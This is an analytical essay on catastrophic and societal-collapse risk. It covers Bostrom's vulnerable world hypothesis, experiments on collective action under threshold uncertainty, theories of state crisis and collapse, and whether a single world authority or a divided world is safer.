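The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

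- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

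Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, and it adds up to devastation | Emissions that warm the earth by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
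| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that people discover too late | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Types 2a and 2b are arms races and commons problems with higher stakes. Type 1 depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause destruction. If one person in ten million wanted to blow up a city, there would be about 800 such people in the world. If only one person in a thousand could build the bomb, we would expect at most one of those 800 to be able to, but if anyone could build it, hundreds of cities would be in danger even though people's motives were the same.

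Type 0 is different because better coordination would not prevent it. Bostrom stipulates that even a well-coordinated world would decide to use the technology, because its benefits would seem to outweigh its risks. Scientists can misjudge such risks. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. More careful research might prevent a disaster of this type.

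Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. People have made a huge number of inventions without destroying civilisation, which suggests that inventions that would destroy it are rare. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody could ask how rare they are in a world that one had already destroyed, and newer technologies may be more powerful than earlier ones.

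We also can't infer much about the risk of catastrophe from the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Nielsen (2023) begins his notes on the hypothesis with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about scientists who wonder why we see no such sign. Other civilisations may destroy themselves, but there may also never have been many, and Sagan thought it premature to despair.

Terrorists have so far found mass destruction difficult. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists. Its attempts to spread anthrax over Tokyo killed no one, and its nerve gas attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have. This is evidence that wanting to cause a catastrophe is not enough, even with considerable resources. We cannot tell from this case how long that will remain true, and defences such as vaccines and disease monitoring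 will have to improve along with the weapons.

Hanson (2018) criticised the idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, when a draft of Bostrom's paper was already available. He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom says that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger policing and global governance, which could do great harm if the wrong people controlled them. That risk might not be worth taking if black balls are very rare, or if narrower measures, such as limiting access to DNA synthesis machines, can handle every type.

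### Paying to prevent a disaster

Testing this with real disasters would be unethical, but researchers have tested it with small amounts of money. In the best-known experiment, published in 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, the students anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If a group collected at least €120, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability they knew in advance.

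| Chance of losing the rest | Groups that reached €120 | Average left per student if everyone pays half | Average left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The top row is more worrying than the last row, where the results look worst but not paying made financial sense because the risk was only 10%. In the top row, half the groups missed the target even though everyone would have been much better off if their group had succeeded, and paying €2 a round was an obvious fair share.

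In real life, people often don't know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 that people could still cooperate when unsure how bad a disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to do to prevent it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by the same researchers, then tested how precise that knowledge has to be. In their game, groups of ten had to buy enough chips between them, or each player would lose €15. Each player could buy ten chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group.

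| Number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 |

Comparing what a chip costs a player with what it is worth to them helps explain the sudden change. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and would otherwise have had 150, leaving it out costs the player €15. If the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. Everyone is then tempted to leave it out, although the chip reduces the group's expected loss by €1.50. If the range is 20 chips, the chip is worth €0.75 to the player, still less than it costs. If the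 range is 10, it is worth €1.50, and buying it makes sense again.

These groups played only once and knew from the start how uncertain they were. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a situation closer to real climate policy, in which a warning might arrive after years of uncertainty. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. The players had ten rounds to pay into a joint account, and would lose 90% of their remaining money if the group paid too little.

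When the groups knew that they needed $120, nine out of ten paid that much. When they knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, three out of ten did. Other groups started with the same uncertainty but learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132, and seven out of ten reached $120. With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that learned the narrower range paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which was just $22 per player.

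Talking can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment with groups of three, seven and eleven in which even very simple messages between players improved cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment, in which some players were richer than others. Groups were much more likely to succeed when players could announce how much they planned to pay, because the richer players could promise to make up for the poorer ones, who were willing to trust them.

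Unlike a student who might lose €40, a government answers to voters and to industries that would pay much of the cost. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) made the game a little more realistic by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The players who did best paid less than their share and left the others to make up the difference. This can still save the group, but a real government might refuse to pay for a rival even if refusing hurts its own people.

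Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and change the rewards for cooperating. Nobody knew exactly how much CFC use the ozone layer could survive, but the Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund meant that a country could gain by joining even if its own emissions made little difference. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions make cooperation difficult than of how often governments will fail. Climate scientists may never locate a tipping point as precisely as Barrett and Dannenberg's players needed, and changing what each country gains by cooperating may be easier than removing the uncertainty.

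## Have past societies broken down because their parts pulled apart?

David Christian fears that civilisation will break down because its parts pull in different directions. We have only one global civilisation, so we can't check how often global civilisations break down this way, but we can look at the hundreds of states and empires that have risen and fallen. Many were bitterly divided before they fell, but so were plenty of societies that survived. A list of divided societies that collapsed is therefore weak evidence that division causes collapse.

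### Turchin's three pressures

The best-known attempt to measure the danger of division is structural-demographic theory. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it, and Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before turning to history, developed it further. They compare revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict the riot or assassination that sets one off, but the pressure builds up over decades, and researchers may be able to measure it. It has three sources:

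- Popular immiseration: most people's living standards decline, or their wages fall behind the growth of the economy.
- Elite overproduction: more people want wealth and high office than there are places for them.
- State fiscal distress: the government is deep in debt and people have stopped trusting it.

When wages grow more slowly than the economy, employers and landowners keep more of what it produces, so more people become rich and want positions of power to match. The number of these positions hardly grows, and some of those who miss out turn against the government. Hong Xiuquan, who led the enormous Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, had repeatedly failed the examinations for official posts.

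*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) multiplies the three pressures together to get a political stress index. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented country, with "relative" wages and elite incomes given as multiples of economic output per person.

| Pressure | Formula | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Urban share × share aged 20–29 ÷ relative wage | 0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 1 = 0.105 | 0.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15 |
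| Elite | Elite share of population ÷ relative elite income ÷ government jobs per person | 0.01 ÷ 10 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.015 ÷ 8 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0375 |
| State | Debt as a share of output × share who distrust the government | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Stress index | All three multiplied | 0.00042 | 0.0027 |

None of the underlying numbers changes by more than 60%, but the index becomes more than six times as high. This captures the idea that the pressures make one another worse. Oddly, it also means that a government without any debt would score zero however poor and angry its people were.

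### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin forecast in the journal *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe, even though violent unrest there had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev later checked the forecast themselves, using an archive of yearly counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations around the world. In the United States and Britain, the numbers rose about tenfold after 2010. France, Italy and Spain had similar increases. The data ended in 2018, so they leave out the huge American protests of 2020 after the police killing of George Floyd.

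Unrest rose as forecast, but it is less clear that it rose for the reasons the theory gives. Before 2010 unrest had peaked at different times in the five countries, and then it rose in all of them together. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, which makes protests easier to organise. Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain. A harder test would compare unrest in countries where the stress index had risen with unrest in countries where it had not.

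Turchin had also found a separate cycle in American history, with violence peaking around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the model and warn against forecasting by counting years. But someone could have guessed 2020 just by adding fifty years to the last peak, so their success is not strong evidence for the three pressures in particular.

The measurements also have problems. The theory is meant to explain revolutions and civil wars, which are too rare in rich democracies to count, so the two researchers counted milder events. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as frequent as riots, and a peaceful demonstration can be a sign that a democracy is working. Their archive also relies on news reports, whose coverage may have changed. They compared its count of American riots with an independent one and found the same broad trends,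 but the comparison stops in 2010, when the forecast begins.

Few other researchers have tried to test the theory. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about the theory, only two of which set out to test it, including one by Turchin and Korotayev. Turchin and Korotayev reply that some twenty detailed studies of crises, from the English Civil War to the Arab Spring in Egypt, support it. But nearly all of these studies cover societies that had a crisis, so they can't show how often societies under the same pressures avoided one.

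### Comparing 168 crises

Hartley's *State crisis theory* compares five research traditions and finds that each has its own explanations and draws on a slightly different set of crises. To address this, Turchin and other researchers at Seshat, a databank of world history, built a database of 168 crises from prehistoric to industrial times and recorded the same facts about each.

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, report that the outcomes of past crises varied enormously. Knowing that a crisis had one kind of consequence, such as an epidemic, did not help predict the others, and they conclude that there is no "typical" crisis. About half of the crises involved a civil war, but only about one in twenty ended in some kind of collapse. Even that figure may be too high, since crises that passed without serious consequences are less likely to have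 left records.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a brief for policymakers, makes the record sound grimmer. It says that the vast majority of crises led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. These outcomes are very different. France lost about three million people during its sixteenth-century Wars of Religion, and its ruling dynasty ended, but the kingdom survived.

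### Four societies that got off lightly

The Seshat researchers then looked for what distinguished the milder cases. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four societies where pressure had built up and unrest had begun, but which avoided the worst: the early Roman Republic, early nineteenth-century England, Russia under Alexander II, and the early twentieth-century United States.

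In all four, some of the people in power supported reforms that reduced their own wealth or privileges. In 494 BCE ordinary Romans occupied a hill outside the city in protest at their debts and military service. Over the next two centuries, Rome's leading families gave them their own officials, redistributed some land, cancelled some debts and abolished debt bondage. In America, the banker J. P. Morgan encouraged President Theodore Roosevelt to seek a compromise in the coal strike of 1902. John D. Rockefeller Jr. began promoting talks with elected workers' representatives after a bloody conflict at Colorado mines he partly owned.

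A less cheerful explanation, based on conquest and war, also fits. All four societies had recently conquered territory, which gave them resources to pay for reforms. Rome and England could send some of their surplus population abroad. Frequent wars also gave rulers a selfish reason to keep potential soldiers healthy and loyal. Hoyer and colleagues present both explanations without claiming to settle which matters more.

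Hoyer and colleagues couldn't have settled the question with four cases chosen because they turned out well. They did not calculate the stress index for these societies, so some may simply have been under less pressure than those that fell apart. Early Rome, for example, shows little sign of state fiscal distress. It is also debatable whether Russia turned out well. Alexander II freed the serfs, but they had to pay for their freedom, many got less or poorer land than before, and half a century later the country had a revolution. Hoyer and colleagues admit that Russia may only have delayed its crisis.

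The policy brief contrasts these societies with Egypt under the Mamluks in the fourteenth century. As floods and plague devastated the country, its rulers spent heavily on monuments to themselves, and a civil war followed in which the sultan was assassinated. The Mamluk empire lasted until 1517, although the brief says it collapsed not long after the war. It therefore survived longer after the war than Russia's tsars did after the reforms. Selfish rulers may well make crises worse, but these two cases are poor evidence that they bring states down sooner.

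### When complexity stops paying

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that the parts of a society break away because the benefits of belonging to it no longer justify the burdens. He does not think internal conflict is the root of the problem. *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, taken from his 1988 book, describes societies as organisations that solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and public works. People use the easiest solutions first, so later ones tend to take more resources and achieve less.

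Suppose an empire digs four canals, using 10 units of grain to dig each one. The first adds 40 units to the harvest, the second 25, the third 12 and the fourth, on the worst land, only 8. Together they add 85 units for the 40 used, but the fourth uses more grain than it adds. Tainter calls the gain from each extra investment the marginal return, and he thinks it eventually declines in most of what complex societies do.

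A society in this position uses up its reserves on ordinary expenses, so it has little left for an invasion or a run of bad harvests. Its provinces pay higher taxes while their roads and defences deteriorate, and independence starts to look attractive. Overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires did little to resist invaders. By this stage the society's parts do have conflicting aims, but a common aim would not help for long, because costs would keep rising. The society would need cheaper solutions or a new source of energy, which past societies usually got by conquest.

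Tainter's theory is hard to refute. There is no agreed unit for measuring complexity, and he says that once returns on complexity decline, collapse needs little more than enough time for a large enough calamity to occur. The theory is therefore consistent with a state falling next year or lasting another five centuries.

Tainter's theory is also hard to tell from Turchin's by looking at a collapsing empire, since both predict high taxes, an empty treasury and rebellion. They differ more about recovery. In Turchin's theory, a society can recover if wages rise and competition within the elite eases, even if its government becomes more complex. This is roughly what happened in the United States from the 1930s to the 1960s. But Americans also had abundant cheap oil, so their recovery also fits Tainter's theory, in which a new source of energy can support more complexity.

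### Drought and cold

Environmental shocks probably don't explain every collapse. Researchers have blamed drought for the fall of Maya cities, the Akkadian Empire in western Asia and Angkor in Cambodia. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) compares how different societies coped with similar conditions. Several Mesoamerican cities thrived in the drought that contributed to the Maya collapse. Russia's Romanov dynasty and China's Tang dynasty fell without any known major environmental shock.

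The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, lets us compare two periods in the same state. Droughts and famines in its first half caused little turmoil, partly because officials stored grain in public granaries and distributed it where people needed it. When similar shocks came in the nineteenth century, farmland was short, elites were competing fiercely and corruption had ruined the granaries, and violence increased sharply. The comparison isn't perfect, because the later Qing also faced Britain and other foreign powers, but it suggests that bad weather does most damage where people have already lost the ability to act together.

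Whether a society survived can depend on whether we look at its state or its people. In the 1590s the Ottoman Empire suffered the eastern Mediterranean's longest drought in six centuries, along with rebellions and disease. The state survived, but some regions lost at least half their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. The reverse may have happened at Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico. The city declined in the ninth century while other settlements nearby grew, some of them in even drier places. Many residents seem to have left to get away from growing inequality.

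### Who loses when a state falls?

Internal division is a central theme of *Goliath's Curse* (2025) by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse. "Goliaths" are his name for large societies that elites rule by domination. In his view, these elites keep enriching themselves until the society becomes too fragile to survive, so inequality causes both the conflict and the collapse. According to Penguin's description, the book draws on more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. States lasted 326 years on average, and the largest only 155, according to the Kirkus review.

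The short lives of large states fit Kemp's argument, but they could have another cause. Some of the largest empires grew by rapid conquest and had little time to build institutions. Alexander the Great's, for example, broke up soon after he died. To support Kemp's argument, the evidence would have to show that more unequal states fell sooner than less unequal ones of similar size and age. Showing that greedy elites ruled the states that collapsed is not enough, because elites ruled nearly all the others too.

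Kemp is more persuasive about who suffers. When the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BCE, kings, priests and warriors lost their power. Greeks also stopped using Linear B, but the script was mainly for palace accounts, so its loss would have mattered little to most farmers. According to The Tyee's (2025) summary of his argument, life after such a collapse was often better for ordinary people.

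But we should be careful not to count only the survivors when we ask whether a collapse left people better off. Tainter notes that populations tend to fall when societies collapse, and those who remain may be better off partly because there are fewer of them. Wages rose for some European workers after the Black Death, but the plague had killed many others. Kemp also thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship, which fell in 1991, but about 200,000 people died in the famine that followed.

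A farmer in 1200 BCE could keep growing food after the palace burned down. Most people now live in towns and depend on strangers for food, water and power. Even if past collapses often freed people, we have little reason to expect that a modern one would.

### How a crisis spreads

Past collapses were mostly regional, but crises can now affect most of the world within weeks. Some researchers call several connected global crises a "polycrisis". Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Global polycrisis* that a crisis begins when a sudden trigger meets a stress that has built up slowly, much as in Turchin's theory. Crises in different systems can be connected in three ways: one stress may weaken several systems at once, a crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another, or crises in two systems may keep making each other worse.

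The food crisis of 2022 involved all three. The pandemic had already strained trade and public budgets in most countries. In February Russia invaded Ukraine, and the fighting closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, so wheat prices jumped. Gas prices jumped too. European factories use gas to make nitrogen fertiliser, so they cut production, which threatened later harvests. Governments that were worried about food supplies at home then restricted food exports. India banned most wheat exports in May. These restrictions pushed world prices up further, which gave other governments a reason to impose their own.

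Sri Lanka could not afford to pay more for imports. Its government had cut taxes in 2019, the pandemic had driven away tourists, and a ban on chemical fertiliser in 2021 had badly damaged the rice harvest. In April 2022, with hardly any foreign currency left for fuel, the government stopped paying its foreign debts. In July crowds occupied the president's residence and he fled the country. Most other governments facing the same prices survived, just as most societies survived the same droughts.

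### Too little coordination or too much connection

The export bans made the shortage worse than the war alone would have. *Climate Endgame*, a paper about the worst that climate change might do, counts people's responses to a danger as part of the risk, and the same reasoning applies to grain. Suppose ten countries each export 20 units, and a war stops one of them. The world market loses 10% of its supply. If the other nine each hold back 5 units to protect their own people, the loss rises to almost a third. This is a coordination failure, and the remedy is for governments to act together. Even countries at war can sometimes do this. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine accepted a plan, brokered by Turkey and the United Nations, under which ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food out of Ukrainian ports over the following year.

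Other breakdowns happen without any conflict of aims. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Everyone involved wanted the computers to work, so more unity would not have helped. The machines were so tightly coupled that a single mistake reached them all in little more than an hour. The remedy is to loosen the connections, for example by updating a few machines first and waiting to see what happens.

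Christian's worry about parts that pull in different directions fits the export bans much better than the crashed computers. Fixing one kind of failure can also make the other worse. After 2022, a government might decide to grow all its own grain so that no foreign ban could hurt it. But suppose two countries each need 100 units, and one harvests 70 and the other 130. If they trade, both have enough, but without trade one is missing almost a third of its food. Putting all the world's reserves under one authority would avoid that problem, but a single bad decision could then leave everyone short. The Qing granaries, while they worked, gave some protection against both dangers, because counties kept their own stocks and officials could move grain to places that ran out.

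## Would a single world authority be safer than a divided world?

A single world authority would remove some dangers and create others. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level), gives reasons both to want one and to fear one.

### All the eggs in one basket

A singleton could end arms races by forbidding the weapons and checking that nobody built them. It could also divide up the stars in advance, to keep the colonists Robin Hanson describes from using up their resources in a race to reach them. Bostrom adds that without a singleton, one state might gain a decisive lead in some technology and take almost everything for itself. A singleton formed earlier could have shared the gains more fairly.

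He also thinks a singleton could change what competition rewards. In Scott Alexander's example of the polluted lake, each fish farmer could save $300 a month by switching off their filter. If an authority fined those who did so $400 a month, they would lose $100 a month by polluting. The farms would still compete, but clean ones would have the advantage.

Bostrom worries most that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Suppose every government has a 10% chance of turning terrible. Whether the world has one government or ten of equal size, each person has a 10% chance of living under a terrible one. But if the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them turn terrible is one in ten billion, compared with 10% for a single government. Real governments don't fail independently, as the spread of fascism between the world wars showed, but they have never all failed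 at once.

The argument depends on how much it matters that some people stay outside a bad regime. Bostrom thinks it matters a good deal, because outsiders can overtake the regime, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, since a country that tried to unite the world by force might start the kind of war a singleton was supposed to prevent.

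### From bands to a world state?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is that people have organised on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. He expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, though cryptography might hinder some kinds of singleton. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

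The world has far fewer independent political units than it did 3,000 years ago. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 in 1000 BCE, and there are now about 200. But the number has recently been rising. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. International bodies have added a layer above states, but states still make the final decisions. Britain, for example, was able to leave the European Union.

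The trend arose because larger groups often conquered smaller ones, and small groups joined together against common enemies. A world state would have no outside enemy, so the second cause should weaken just before the final step to a single state. Conquest has also become harder, because a great power with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader. Even before nuclear weapons, states tended to combine against anyone who came close to dominating them. The economist Mark Koyama (2021) notes in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that other powers did this to the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon.

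A better argument for Bostrom's conclusion relies on the word "eventually". Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that a singleton forms, and that it lasts forever once formed. After 7,000 years, the chance that one exists is about 50%, and it keeps rising. The argument works only if the singleton is permanent, which Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make possible. It could also fail if people settle other planets first, because he does not count a world government as a singleton while independent colonies are within reach.

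### Tyranny without neighbours

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers how a world government might go wrong permanently. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of people's lives, have so far been fairly short-lived. Hitler ruled for twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or we have just been lucky.

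He thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession. A regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders still believes in it. But a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to learn from them to avoid falling behind, and this exposes its future leaders to demoralising outside influences. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, studied in New York and spent ten years as the Soviet ambassador to Canada before helping Mikhail Gorbachev design the reforms that preceded the Soviet collapse. A regime without rivals could shield its future leaders from such influences.

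A regime without neighbours would also face no pressure from emigration. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before it closed the border in Berlin in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans began leaving in large numbers again, and the government fell within months. People could not escape a world government, which is a central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*.

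Invasion has ended some of the worst regimes. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years and stopped only when Vietnam invaded, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers. If a world government became as brutal, there would be no outside country to invade and stop it.

The example of a better society may be a weaker check than it seems. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach a few areas. In a 2009 study, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups and found that those who could watch were, if anything, more content with their government, perhaps because the programmes entertained them. North Korea has outlasted the Soviet Union despite having a rich and free neighbour that speaks the same language.

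Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are mostly guesswork. They also allow for the possibility that the world never unites, whereas someone deciding whether to unite it needs to know how likely tyranny would be afterwards. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a world government in the next thousand years, and that lasting tyranny could come only through one. Caplan's 5% would then mean that a world government had a 20% chance of ending in lasting tyranny.

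Tyrannies might also soften without outside pressure. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* argued that a dictator removes everyone who is nearly as ruthless, so whoever takes over is bound to be milder. The reader thought North Korea might be an exception because the ruling family can train its own heirs. Rivals can even help a tyrant, since a foreign enemy provides an excuse for emergency powers. These are reasons to doubt that a world tyranny would last forever, but even a few generations of it would do serious harm.

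### What Europe gained from division

Caplan warns about the worst that unity could do, but some historians argue that division has done a lot of good, and that the modern world depended on it. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel points out that the Roman Empire ruled more than 80% of Europe's people and no later power ruled more than about 20%, whereas large empires kept returning in China, the Middle East and India. He believes that Europe's failure to rebuild its empire was the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution.

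One reason is that no ruler could suppress an idea across all of Europe. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's works, he had his last great book printed in the Dutch city of Leiden. Suppose Europe has twenty rulers who decide independently, each with a 90% chance of banning a certain book. The chance that at least one allows it is 88%, compared with 10% under a single emperor who is equally likely to ban it.

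Scheidel also stresses that minorities and dissidents could move to another country and take their skills and money with them. The Cato Institute notes in its review of the book that merchants could choose between routes, which kept tolls down. Koyama adds that Europe's kings were too weak to collect much tax without the nobility's agreement, and that bargaining over taxes gradually produced representative institutions and more stable government.

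Division alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. Southeast Asia was also divided, into much smaller and more fragile states than Europe, and did not have one. In a passage quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Scheidel credits Europe's combination of "pervasive political splintering and overarching cultural integration". A scholar in Leiden could read what one in Florence had written because both knew Latin.

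### Why Europe stayed divided

Some other factor might have made Europe both rich in ideas and politically divided, so it helps to know where the division came from. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether geography could explain it. They split the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each reaching about a day's walk from its centre. They treated every hexagon as an independent state in 1000 BCE and simulated wars and rebellions in five-year steps until 1500 CE.

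Fertile hexagons are more likely to be fought over, and the side with more resources usually wins. On easy ground, a state with 30 units of resources beats a state with 10 three times out of four. In very rugged country, two thirds of wars end without a conquest, so the stronger state wins only a quarter and the weaker about 8%. Hexagons on a state's border sometimes break away, especially if the border is long.

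The researchers measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's hexagons and adding the results. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. They ran each version thirty times.

| Version of the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Real geography | China ends close to 1, Europe at about 0.2 |
| No obstacles from mountains, sea or climate | Europe unites too, but a few centuries after China |
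| Every hexagon equally fertile | Almost the same as with real geography |
| No obstacles and equal fertility | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

China has a large, fertile northern plain from which one state could conquer the rest, while mountains and seas separate several European regions of similar strength. The simulation leaves out alliances and improvements in weapons, and it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. Still, its results make it less likely that a special European love of liberty caused both Europe's division and its later growth.

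Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues do not show that division made Europe rich. They take that claim from other historians, and it is much harder to test because the Industrial Revolution began only once. Europe had been divided for over a thousand years by then, and Britain also had cheap coal and an overseas empire. China under the Song dynasty, which ruled a huge population, developed movable type and gunpowder weapons. Scheidel could reply that the Song had dangerous rivals to the north. He also argues that the other explanations for Europe's growth depend on the absence of an empire. That may be true, but it would make division necessary for growth but not sufficient.

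### When the damage stays local

In an interview about his book *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel (2020) accepts that fragmentation "caused a lot of suffering both within Europe and around the world". The Thirty Years' War killed several million people in the seventeenth century, and competing European states conquered much of the planet. Unity did not bring China reliable peace either, since people within a single empire can still fight over who controls the government. The Taiping rebellion killed at least 20 million people.

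If twenty actors decide separately, at least one will probably do what most of the others reject. Having many rulers is therefore a benefit when most of them would ban Galileo's book, but it also makes it more likely that someone will release a dangerous virus, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Division worked well for Europe partly because a king who ruined his country usually left its neighbours intact, and they could learn from his mistakes.

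A large nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it, and an engineered disease could reach every country. But most experiments, including new tax systems, school reforms and most new machines, still do little damage elsewhere if they fail. The case for a divided world therefore still holds for most of what governments do, and is weakest for a small number of technologies.

How these dangers compare with tyranny depends partly on when the risk of tyranny arises. Suppose division carries a 0.1% chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe, and a world authority would remove that risk but have a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny when it is founded. Division would then be safer over a century, but the authority would be safer over any period longer than about 220 years. If the authority could instead turn tyrannical in any year, a longer period would not favour it, and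 we would have to compare the two yearly risks, neither of which is known.

### Is the world already too uniform?

Bostrom worries that independent powers may not be able to work together, while Hanson worries that people everywhere are becoming too alike, whatever their governments do. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's habits and the habits that help a group survive tend to spread. He compares the process to driving a car, which stays on the road only if it is not going too fast, the road is not too winding and the steering works.

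Cultural evolution similarly needs many different cultures, strong selection between them, surroundings that change slowly, and cultures that do not drift too quickly for other reasons. Hanson thinks all four conditions held three hundred years ago. Most people lived in one of several hundred thousand peasant cultures, each reluctant to change. If a culture adopted a harmful custom, it soon suffered famine or war, and its neighbours took over. Surroundings changed slowly, with the human population doubling only about once every thousand years.

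Since then, nation-building has merged the peasant cultures into a couple of hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks the world's elites now share a single culture. The economy doubles in less than twenty years, activists change customs on purpose, and peace and wealth mean cultures hardly ever die. An example with invented numbers shows the danger of having only one culture. If each culture has a 10% chance per generation of adopting a ruinous custom, a world of a thousand cultures loses about a hundred per generation and can replace them, while a world with one culture has a 65% chance of ruin within ten generations.

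Hanson worries about customs and rules that people can't easily change alone. Technology still improves quickly, because a firm can try a new machine by itself. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, he gives the example of organ donation, where Iran is the only country with different rules (it lets people sell a kidney). If Iran's system were better, other countries would have only one example to learn from. A world authority would presumably make more rules of this kind.

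His strongest example is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, until small religious groups with large families make up most of humanity. There are now about 400,000 Amish, a Christian group who live mostly in rural North America. If they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be about 13 billion of them in three centuries. But throughout that time, hardly any of their children could leave or decide to have smaller families.

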